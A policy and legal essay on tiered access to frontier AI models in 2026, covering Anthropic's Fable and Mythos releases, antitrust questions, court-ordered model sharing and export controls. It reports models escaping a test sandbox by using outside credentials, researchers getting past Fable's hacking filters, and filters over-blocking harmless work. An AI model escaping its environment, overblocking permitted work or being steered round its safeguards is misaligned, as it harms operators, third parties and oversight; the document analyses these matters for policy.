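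Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Shevlane suggested that developers could go further and offer different tiers of access to different types of user. By 2026, the largest developers were doing this for hacking and biology capabilities.

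### Anthropic's tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly all major operating systems and browsers. Instead of releasing the model, it started Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software. The organisations included Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to a newsletter by the law firm Cravath (2026). Members could use the model only for this purpose and were to share what they learned with one another.

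In June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but it passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic gave it to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers through Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government, and promised to admit more users later.

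By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table draws on that announcement and on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Route | Who gets in | What they can do |
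|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any customer | General work, without high-risk hacking tasks or most biology research |
| Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic approves for one of the two programmes | Security or biology work that Fable blocks |
| Claude Security, an Anthropic product | Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan, without verification | Use Mythos 5.2 to scan code for flaws and track repairs |

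Fable and Mythos cost the same per token, so Anthropic does not charge extra for the restricted tier. When Fable blocks a request about hacking, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks one about biology, Opus 5 does. The biology filter is broad because Anthropic judged in September that the previous version of the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon.

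Anthropic checks for patterns of misuse across many requests, because a series of questions that each look harmless can together amount to an attack. It normally keeps records of use for 30 days to do this. Some customers don't want their data held by a supplier that may also be a competitor. Anthropic is testing a system with Salesforce, Stripe and others that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure and checks them there automatically. An authority that wanted to know how customers used Mythos would have to obtain these records from Anthropic or its customers.

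### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and OpenAI invites some researchers to use more permissive models. Approved users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said at the launch that it would expand access and relax these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. By November, OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes as able to find and exploit security flaws. As with Anthropic's programmes, the company that sells the model decides who may use its restricted abilities.

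### Whether Glasswing breaks the Sherman Act

In *Project Glasswing*, an April 2026 ProMarket article, Madhavi Singh warns that the consortium may violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors in the group exchange technical information and best practices, which could lead them to compete less. Members also have a powerful model that their rivals lack. Google can repair its browser while other browser makers wait, and CrowdStrike, a large security company, can use the model while smaller security firms cannot. If Anthropic later releases the model to everyone, the outsiders will be easier to attack. Singh thinks a court might treat this as a group boycott and condemn it without weighing its effects.

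The boycott argument requires evidence that the members agreed to keep others out. If Anthropic alone chose the members, it was selecting its customers, which American law mostly allows a supplier to do. Even if the members did agree, a court would probably look at the effects. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competition. Mythos Preview may have been essential to some security firms in April, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was also much better at hacking than earlier models.

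According to AI Central, a court that weighs the effects of the cooperation asks whether it is reasonably tied to its legitimate aim and whether the members shaped the rules to suit themselves. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the safety reason is insincere. Companies have had little official guidance on this since December 2024, when the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies took comments on a replacement from 23 February to 24 April 2026, according to *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026).

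Anthropic's best defence is that early access gives defenders time. When a Glasswing member repairs a flaw in Windows or Linux, the repair protects every user, including the member's competitors. That is a good answer for shared software, but early access does not help a small company whose own product no member has examined. Singh's browser example has also become weaker since April, because Mozilla, whose Firefox browser competes with Google's Chrome, has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find flaws. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of scans with the previous version.

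Singh also notes that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, and that its eventual release did little harm. Some critics therefore suspect that the secrecy around Mythos is marketing. Mythos Preview's clear lead in CAISI's hacking test makes that suspicion less plausible.

She proposes that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The process could limit what members share and how long they have exclusive access, and check that they use the model only for security. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued such letters for companies supplying protective equipment and medicines. A letter makes a later lawsuit much less likely but does not rule one out.

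### Limits on help with AI research

A security firm can apply for access to Mythos if Fable refuses to help it, but there is no such option for a laboratory that wants the best Claude model to help it build a competing one.

The restrictions began with Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's original description, which a reader quoted in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, Anthropic would make Claude less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Customers would not see when the limits applied. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from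 fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those percentages are a poor measure of the effect on competition, because few organisations train frontier models. Suppose Anthropic had 300,000 business customers (an invented number). Then 0.1% of them would be 300, enough to include every serious rival.

The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the filters on hacking and biology but called the limits on frontier model development "the damaging part of the safety story". Anthropic soon made those limits visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. A note of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms the change and refers to the "initial version" of these safeguards. The change matters for enforcement because a rival cannot challenge a restriction without knowing it exists.

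In November, Anthropic went further and limited the model itself. Help Net Security reports that while training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic held back improvement in skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better model architectures and optimising the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic says the models perform about as well in these areas as Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, and that ordinary coding did not suffer. The change therefore affects laboratories but hardly affects makers of coding tools. Because Fable and Mythos are versions of the same model, customers approved for Mythos face the same limits.

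METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested an early version before release. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a description of that version as "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model", which supports the report that Anthropic weakened the version it released. METR found the early version substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely to fully automate Anthropic's research.

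In a separate investigation of Anthropic as a whole, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI systems that help with AI research probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the published version, including METR's analysis of what might slow the process down.

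These findings make the safety concern credible, because models that improve their successors could advance faster than they can be tested. They also show how valuable the withheld help might be to a rival. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people were randomly given either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One task in a pilot cannot establish how much faster a whole laboratory would work, and the gap between the withheld version and Opus 5.5 may be smaller or larger than the gap between the two models tested.

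Anthropic kept using stronger models itself. METR's estimate of faster progress covered an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, Anthropic's own research is an obvious source of it. Anthropic could answer that it can supervise its own researchers but can't control what a customer does with a faster training method. That answer is reasonable, but a company that wanted to slow its rivals would say the same thing.

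A third possible motive is staying under the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for models that greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not double the rate of progress, with an estimate of 1.88 times and a range of 1.62 to 2.28. thezvi suspects that Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay under two. The day after the launch, Anthropic stated in a document for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. An investigator could test these explanations by asking for the internal papers that proposed the training change.

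An ordinary duty to treat customers alike would not help a rival laboratory, because Anthropic limits every customer in the same way. The duty would also have to cover Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic would then have to sell the stronger version of the model, use the weaker one itself, or persuade an independent evaluator that only its own staff could use the stronger one safely.

### Building a mandate on tiers

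Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access gives AI companies too much power. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say in how others use it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House adviser, puts more weight on wide access, arguing that if only a few organisations can use the best models, they will mostly be ones that already have economic and political power. A mandate could draw on both arguments by making the ordinary tier available to as many users as possible and having governments or independent bodies set the rules for the restricted tier.

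The ordinary tier would be open to everyone, including competitors, on equal terms. The developer would have to tell customers whenever it blocked a request or passed it to a weaker model. It should also publish how often its filters stop harmless work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with equally robust safeguards. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

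The developer would publish criteria for admission to the restricted tier, based on an applicant's purpose, identity and security rather than its size. Glasswing had no such criteria when Singh wrote, and she could not tell how Anthropic had defined critical infrastructure. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard procedures for admitting researchers, partly so that well-connected institutions don't get all the places. A court could start from the same criteria when deciding who qualifies for access under an order.

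The mandate should also bar a developer from favoring its own products. Claude Security brings Mythos to Enterprise customers who have not passed verification, but the maker of a competing code scanner seems to need Anthropic's approval to use the same model. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason, because its product limits what customers can ask Mythos to do, but a competitor could build the same limits into its scanner. The mandate should let an independent tester check the competitor's product and, if it is equally safe, require Anthropic to supply the model on the same terms.

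Applicants would also need a way to appeal. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply, 1% of them intend harm, and the developer's checks reject 90% of the dangerous applicants and 5% of the honest ones. The developer would refuse 90 dangerous applicants and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the refusals would be mistakes. The kind of specialist who would review API cut-offs could also decide these appeals. Applicants would keep the ordinary tier during the appeal, and the developer would not have to admit them before the decision.

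### Where tiers fail

In the same example, ten dangerous applicants pass the checks. Others may get in by stealing an approved user's credentials. If 1,000 organisations have 20 users each and one login in a thousand is stolen every year, thieves get 20 working accounts a year. Because vetting happens only at the start, developers also have to monitor approved users and limit how much each account can do. These measures reduce the harm from a stolen account, but developers may not notice the theft before the thief has what he wants.

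Safeguards can also fail in the ordinary tier. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who gets past Fable's hacking filters has something close to Mythos. Anthropic's limits on AI research skills don't have this weakness because they were built in during training, but for the same reason Anthropic can't lift them for a trusted customer. If a skill is too dangerous for any filter to be adequate, a developer could train two separate models, at much greater cost.

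Vetting the customer does not guarantee that the model will act safely. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened test environment. The models could solve most of the tests only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of the tests, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. An honest security firm could therefore use the model on its own network and still damage someone else's.

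Favouritism is harder to detect than a stolen login, because a developer can describe almost any choice of customers as caution. Amazon and Google, both major investors in Anthropic, were early members of Glasswing, but they would probably have qualified without those investments because they maintain software that much of the world depends on. An authority could compare how long investors and rivals of similar standing waited for approval, and how often Anthropic refused each group.

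## Deciding who may receive mandated access

When a court orders a developer to share a model, someone has to decide which applicants may receive it. No court seems to have done this for an AI model yet. The closest precedents are two American monopoly cases, in which judges ordered Google to share search data and Microsoft to disclose technical information about Windows.

### What Google must share

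In his September 2025 ruling, Judge Mehta refused to order the immediate sale of Google's Chrome browser, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains. The exact terms of the sharing that he did order are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed on 5 December. Google must provide:

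- data from its index of the web, including each page's address, the dates on which Google first saw and last visited it, and a spam score;
- data about users' searches that Google used to build two of its own models, at least twice during the six-year judgment;
- search results and text ads, which rivals receive through an API under five-year licences.

Rivals pay marginal cost for the index and user data, meaning what it costs Google to supply one more copy. In the first year, a rival may use Google's results for at most 40% of its American queries, and the limit then falls so that rivals have to build their own search engines. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects building one to take substantial investment, because Google has to supply only a small part of what a search engine needs.

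Mehta's order to share user data doesn't cover Google's algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models, the items that most resemble model weights.

### The test for a Qualified Competitor

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can use these remedies. The applicant must offer, or be a potential entrant in, general search, search text ads or AI products that answer questions on a wide range of subjects. It must then satisfy three conditions in the final judgment:

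1. It meets the approved data security standards and agrees to regular security and privacy audits.
2. It shows "a plan to invest and compete in or with" the markets for general search or search text ads.
3. It "does not pose a risk to the national security of the United States".

The Justice Department and the states that sued Google decide whether an applicant qualifies, after consulting a technical committee of experts. Google wanted the court to decide. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta answered that enforcing a judgment is the government's job, and pointed out that Google itself had warned against judges acting as "central planners".

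Google persuaded Judge Mehta that recipients should have to requalify every year. Its lawyers argued that a firm could present a plan to compete, collect valuable data and then drop the plan. The government called yearly renewal red tape and preferred audits. Mehta replied that the harm would probably have happened before anyone had a reason to start an audit. He expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew without trouble.

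Recipients also need a licence for the data. They may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search ads or an AI product, and may not sell or share it unless the technical committee or the court agrees. Mehta allowed this exception because a recipient might have a good reason to share data with a joint-venture partner.

Two features of this test would need to change for AI. It applies the same conditions to the dataset and the API, although Google can switch off an API but cannot take back a dataset. The judgment also gives outsiders no rights except to complain to Google's compliance officer or the technical committee, so it gives no appeal to an applicant that the plaintiffs reject.

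### Where the appeals stand

In May 2026, Google asked the appeals court in Washington to throw out the ruling (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Failing that, it wants the court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the case covered and have succeeded without Google's help. The enforcers have asked for more, including a possible ban on paying to be the default search engine (Perlman, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*, 2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

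The technical committee told Mehta in November that AI companies could receive Google's search results under a restriction that blocked "grounding", or giving a model search results on which to base its answers, according to Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). A chatbot maker would probably want the results mainly for grounding, so a restriction on use can determine whether access is worth having.

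### Section III.J of the Microsoft decree

The 2002 decree required Microsoft to disclose the interfaces and communication protocols that other companies' software needed to work with Windows. Section III.J let Microsoft withhold details, such as keys, authorisation tokens and enforcement criteria, if disclosing them would compromise the security of particular installations of anti-piracy, anti-virus, software licensing, digital rights management, encryption or authentication systems. Microsoft could also withhold anything that a government agency lawfully told it not to disclose.

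The exception was narrow. A competitor could learn how Windows checks a user's identity without receiving the keys that protect any particular customer.

Microsoft still had to license other information about its security systems, but it could require the licensee to:

- have no history of software piracy or wilful violation of intellectual property rights;
- have a "reasonable business need" for the information, for a planned or existing product;
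- meet reasonable, objective standards, set by Microsoft, for the "authenticity and viability of its business";
- pay for an outside tester, approved by Microsoft, to check the programs that used the information.

A developer that offers a model through an API can keep its filter settings secret, just as Microsoft could withhold enforcement criteria, and customers can still use the model. If the developer must hand over the weights, it usually cannot hold back a hazardous skill, because that skill is in the same file as the useful ones. Unless the developer has trained a version without that skill, safety depends almost entirely on who receives the file.

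### A procedure for AI models

A court could build a procedure for AI from both precedents, with stricter tests for weights than for inference.

| Test | Inference through an API | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Verified company and owners | Also every person able to copy the file |
| Business need | A planned or existing product | Proof that inference and fine-tuning through the API would not be enough |
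| Security | Protected accounts and replaceable login keys | Isolated servers and a simulated break-in before delivery |
| Permitted uses | Any lawful product within published safety rules | Only the products named in the licence |
| Onward transfer | Service to the product's users, but no resale of raw access | None without the authority's permission, including altered copies |
| Audit | Inspection of the developer's logs after a warning sign | Regular and surprise inspections, with a record of every copy |
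| Suspension | Immediate, with written reasons within days | An order to stop and delete, which is hard to verify |
| Appeal | Quick review by a specialist | The same review, with no delivery until it ends |

A yearly eligibility check can miss a takeover. If Cursor had qualified in July 2026, it would have kept its status until the following summer, even though SpaceX bought it in August. Recipients should therefore have to report a sale before it closes. If a recipient uses an API, the authority can continue or suspend access while it reviews the new owner. A recipient that holds model weights should need approval before the sale closes, because the buyer could copy them on its first day.

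AEI's *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* asks how a court can stop competitors from relying on Google's innovations instead of investing in their own. Mehta's requirement that recipients have a plan to compete partly answers this and would suit a rival AI laboratory. But it would wrongly exclude a hospital that wants a model for discharge letters and has no plan to compete with anyone. Microsoft's test of a reasonable business need fits the hospital better.

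**Security.** Thieves will go after the least protected copy, so a recipient of weights should protect them at least as well as the developer does. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for weights. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth the most determined operations of the most capable states. A court could choose the level according to how dangerous the model is.

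Limiting how fast data can leave the servers is a useful precaution. A thief could copy a 1,000-gigabyte file of weights in about two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives guards time to notice. The slower line could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of answers per second, enough for a large business. A speed limit doesn't stop an employee who can walk out with a disk.

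Google has to supply results only for searches by human users in the United States, not for automated queries. An AI mandate cannot copy that rule, because a coding agent may send hundreds of automated requests to finish one task for one person. The licence could instead allow any request that serves the recipient's own product. A coding tool could then pass answers to its users, including a competitor's employees, but could not resell access to the model itself.

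The Google judgment contains two procedures for suspending a recipient's access. If Google believes in good faith that a recipient has broken the terms for search results, it can use its contractual rights immediately, while notifying the technical committee. For text ads, it must give notice first. If the plaintiffs object and go to court, Google must wait two weeks or until the judge decides whether to take up the matter. An AI developer should be able to act immediately on suspected misuse, because an attack could be over within two weeks. The slower procedure is better for disputes about payment or branding, where a sudden cut-off would do more damage than a delay.

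### How much a screen can do

Some illustrative numbers show why the tests must be stricter for weights. Of 200 applicants, two are malicious. The screen catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. It therefore refuses about 10 of the 198 legitimate firms (0.05 × 198 = 9.9). Each malicious applicant has a 10% chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one does is

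1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%.

On average, 0.2 malicious applicants get in. If one of them does one unit of damage per week and the developer cuts off its API access after four weeks, the expected damage is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units. If the applicant receives the model's weights instead, the damage might continue for 26 weeks, until a free model of equal ability appears and the weights no longer give it an advantage. The expected damage is then 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 units. If the applicant also gives copies to nine others who do the same damage, the total is 52 units.

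A 19% risk may therefore be tolerable for an API whose developer watches for misuse and can stop it. It is much harder to accept for weights, because one wrongly approved recipient can pass copies to any number of attackers. Even API access is safe enough only if four weeks of misuse cannot cause a catastrophe, so a model with very dangerous capabilities also needs restricted tiers.

A second screen as accurate as the first would reduce the 19% to about 2%, but it would raise the number of legitimate firms refused from 10 to 19. The improvement depends on the two screens making independent mistakes, and a front company with convincing papers might pass both.

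Honest recipients of model weights could pose a larger risk than dishonest ones, because their copies could be stolen. If the first screen admits 188 honest recipients and each has a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁸, or about 85%. With five recipients, it is about 5%. Checking applicants' intentions does not reduce this risk, so a court that orders a licence for weights should limit the number of copies as well as vet the recipients.

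### Whether the dominant firm should have a say

The developer knows its model's dangers better than any official, and it may recognise an applicant it has already banned under another name. Google also made a useful contribution to the search judgment by proposing yearly renewal, which the government had opposed.

But a dominant firm also gains each time an applicant is refused access. Google (2025) complained that the enforcers' definition would make far more firms eligible than they had previously sought, and Mehta largely rejected Google's narrower definition. In Europe, Google had more control over the terms on which it first offered search data under the Digital Markets Act. According to Macfarlanes, the European Commission found that Google's restrictive licensing conditions had limited how many competitors used the data.

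An applicant's file is also valuable in itself because it may describe unreleased products. In June 2026, Mehta ruled that Google could not see everything that would-be rivals submitted to the technical committee, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Judge Limits Google's Access To Search Rival's Data*.

These cases support giving the developer a chance to object but no vote. The developer could learn an applicant's name, owners and security arrangements, and have perhaps two weeks to submit evidence. The authority would not share the applicant's product plans with the developer. The deadline is important because objections take time. In October 2026, Google was still arguing that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Later that month, Mehta told the parties he was worried about how long the preparations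 were taking (Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

The authority should check the developer's claims as well as the recipients'. European rivals that license Google's search data from January 2027 must pass external audits, and DuckDuckGo has asked who will check Google's self-reported figures on costs and filtering (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026). Google may remove very long or uncommon queries to protect privacy (Mint, *Google challenges EU search-data order*, 2026), but removing too many would make the data less useful. An AI developer could similarly weaken the model it delivers and give safety as the reason.

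### Whether security standards shut out small firms

Good security has a large fixed cost. If protecting a set of weights costs $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $200 million spends 1% of it on protection, while a start-up with $4 million spends half. Mehta expected three companies to renew easily, all of them well established. He thought yearly renewal would not burden newcomers much either, but he was discussing paperwork, not the cost of guarding a model.

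Lowering the security standard for small firms would be a mistake, because a stolen copy is equally dangerous whoever lost it. Most small firms can avoid the cost by using inference, which requires them to protect only their accounts. Those that need weights could share a secure host, which would hold one copy, run each firm's fine-tuned version and let nobody download the file. If ten firms shared the $2 million cost, each would pay $200,000. Keeping one copy instead of ten would also reduce the risk of theft. If each copy had a 1% yearly risk, the yearly chance of a theft would fall from about 10% to 1%.

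The companies best able to run such a host are the large cloud providers, so a start-up might stop depending on one rival but come to depend on another. The authority could choose an independent host or bar the host's product teams from seeing customers' work. A hospital that is not allowed to send records off site could not use the host, and would have to pay for its own security or accept a weaker model that needs less security.

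### Who is liable when a recipient leaks

Neither the Google judgment nor the Microsoft decree settles who compensates the public if a recipient leaks what it received. The recipient is the natural choice because it controls the servers and staff. But a small company may be unable to pay, and then the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to be careful.

In another invented case, a start-up with $5 million in assets holds weights whose leak would cause $500 million of harm. For $1 million a year, it could reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. The public would gain 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. The start-up can lose only its $5 million, so it would gain just $100,000 a year. That is less than the protection costs, so it would not buy it.

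Compulsory insurance would lead the start-up to buy the better protection, provided the insurer charged according to risk. With $100 million of cover, the protection would lower the premium by about $2 million. The remaining premium would still be at least $1 million, so the start-up would pay at least $2 million a year for protection and insurance together. Compulsory insurance therefore makes small recipients more careful but excludes some of them, which is another reason to use a shared host.

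Holding the developer liable for harm resulting from mandated access would be unfair if it had objected to the recipient, and would give it a reason to fight every application. Complete immunity would give the developer less reason to warn recipients about weaknesses it knew of. A statute could protect a developer that delivered the model as ordered and disclosed known hazards, but hold it liable for leaks it caused or dangers it concealed.

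Victims would also have to prove which recipient's copy of the weights leaked. The developer could make tiny changes to each copy so that a leak could be traced to its source, though a thief might obscure these changes with further training.

A pathogen or a large cyberattack could cause more harm than any insurer would cover. American law handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, with a cap on their total liability. A pool for model recipients could give victims some compensation, but it could not get the weights back. If no insurer will cover an applicant at a price the applicant can afford, the authority should treat that as evidence against granting access to the weights.

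## Equal-access duties and limits on foreign rivals

An American developer might have to refuse a European company that passed every security check for mandated access, because of who owns the company or where its engineers were born. Competition law generally protects businesses regardless of nationality, while export controls, the rules on what may leave a country, are designed to treat some foreigners differently. A developer subject to both could break American law by serving a customer, or European law by refusing the same customer.

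### The 2025 control on weights

The US government first placed export controls on AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a regulation known as the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned chips, but according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it also required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to any other country. This requirement applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

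BIS would normally have approved recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in a listed partner country, such as Germany, Japan or the UK, and refused the rest. Poland was not on the list, so BIS would probably have refused a Polish start-up, even though EU competition law gives it the same protection as a German one.

The rule exempted open-weight models because American export law does not cover published software and technology. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) adds that the exemption reflected the government's view of the risks and benefits at the time. BIS also exempted closed models that took less computing to train than the most advanced published model. If a competition court had ordered a developer to publish a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer operations would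 have been exempt too, including those of developers who were not part of the case.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until 16 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

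### Who lost access in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

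According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order covered companies incorporated abroad and anyone, wherever they lived, who was not a US citizen or lawful resident. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users. Its older models stayed available.

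| Users | Did the order cover them? | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| American customers of Fable 5 | No, but Anthropic switched them off too | 1 July |
| Foreign customers of Fable 5 | Yes | 1 July |
| More than 100 US institutions approved for Mythos 5 | Only their foreign staff | From 26 June, foreign staff included |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Yes | Mythos 5 from 26 June; the Fable 5 restriction ended on 30 June |
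| Mythos 5 partners outside the United States | Yes | The restriction ended on 30 June, but Anthropic was still arranging their return with the government |

The last row matters for an access mandate because foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks with the US government when Anthropic announced that the controls were gone. The next day, Anthropic wrote that access to both models was restored, but it didn't mention those partners.

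The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made the model find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On the day of the order, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

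Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July, saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He credited such evaluations to CAISI, the government's testing body. According to Hyperdimensional, CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of that period. The government has not published an evaluation, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the tests. On that account, the marginal risk from this technique was close to zero. A worse technique may still have existed, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a way past all of Fable's hacking safeguards.

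On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order. According to DW, Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic promised, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

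### Whether answering a prompt is an export

A developer that sends model weights to a company abroad has probably exported technology. It is much less clear that a developer exports anything when it answers questions from abroad on its own servers. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export law developed around separate transfers of identifiable items, not services that people can use at any time.

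BIS had itself advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. It gave this advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and the opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also restricted users in every country by relying on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

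The government's best reply is that a customer can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow transfer of those abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The comparison supports Anthropic's position, but it does not cover users abroad.

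The distinction between weights and API access matters more to someone designing a mandate than who was right about Fable. An order to license weights to a foreign rival would conflict with export law whenever a control applied, but an order for API access might not, unless courts accept the government's reading of the law or Congress changes it.

### What Congress has passed

Congress has not yet passed a law on foreigners' remote use of AI models. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*).

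Supporters of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting, in other countries, advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. But the bill's text in the Congressional Record covers any controlled item that a foreign person uses over a network, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. A controlled model would fit that definition. One cosponsor told the House that "remote access" meant access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the bill's definition names no countries. If the bill became law unchanged, a future secretary would have a firmer legal basis for restricting a French company's API access than Lutnick had in June.

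The BIS rule of November 2026 is narrower. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, but it does not regulate the use of models.

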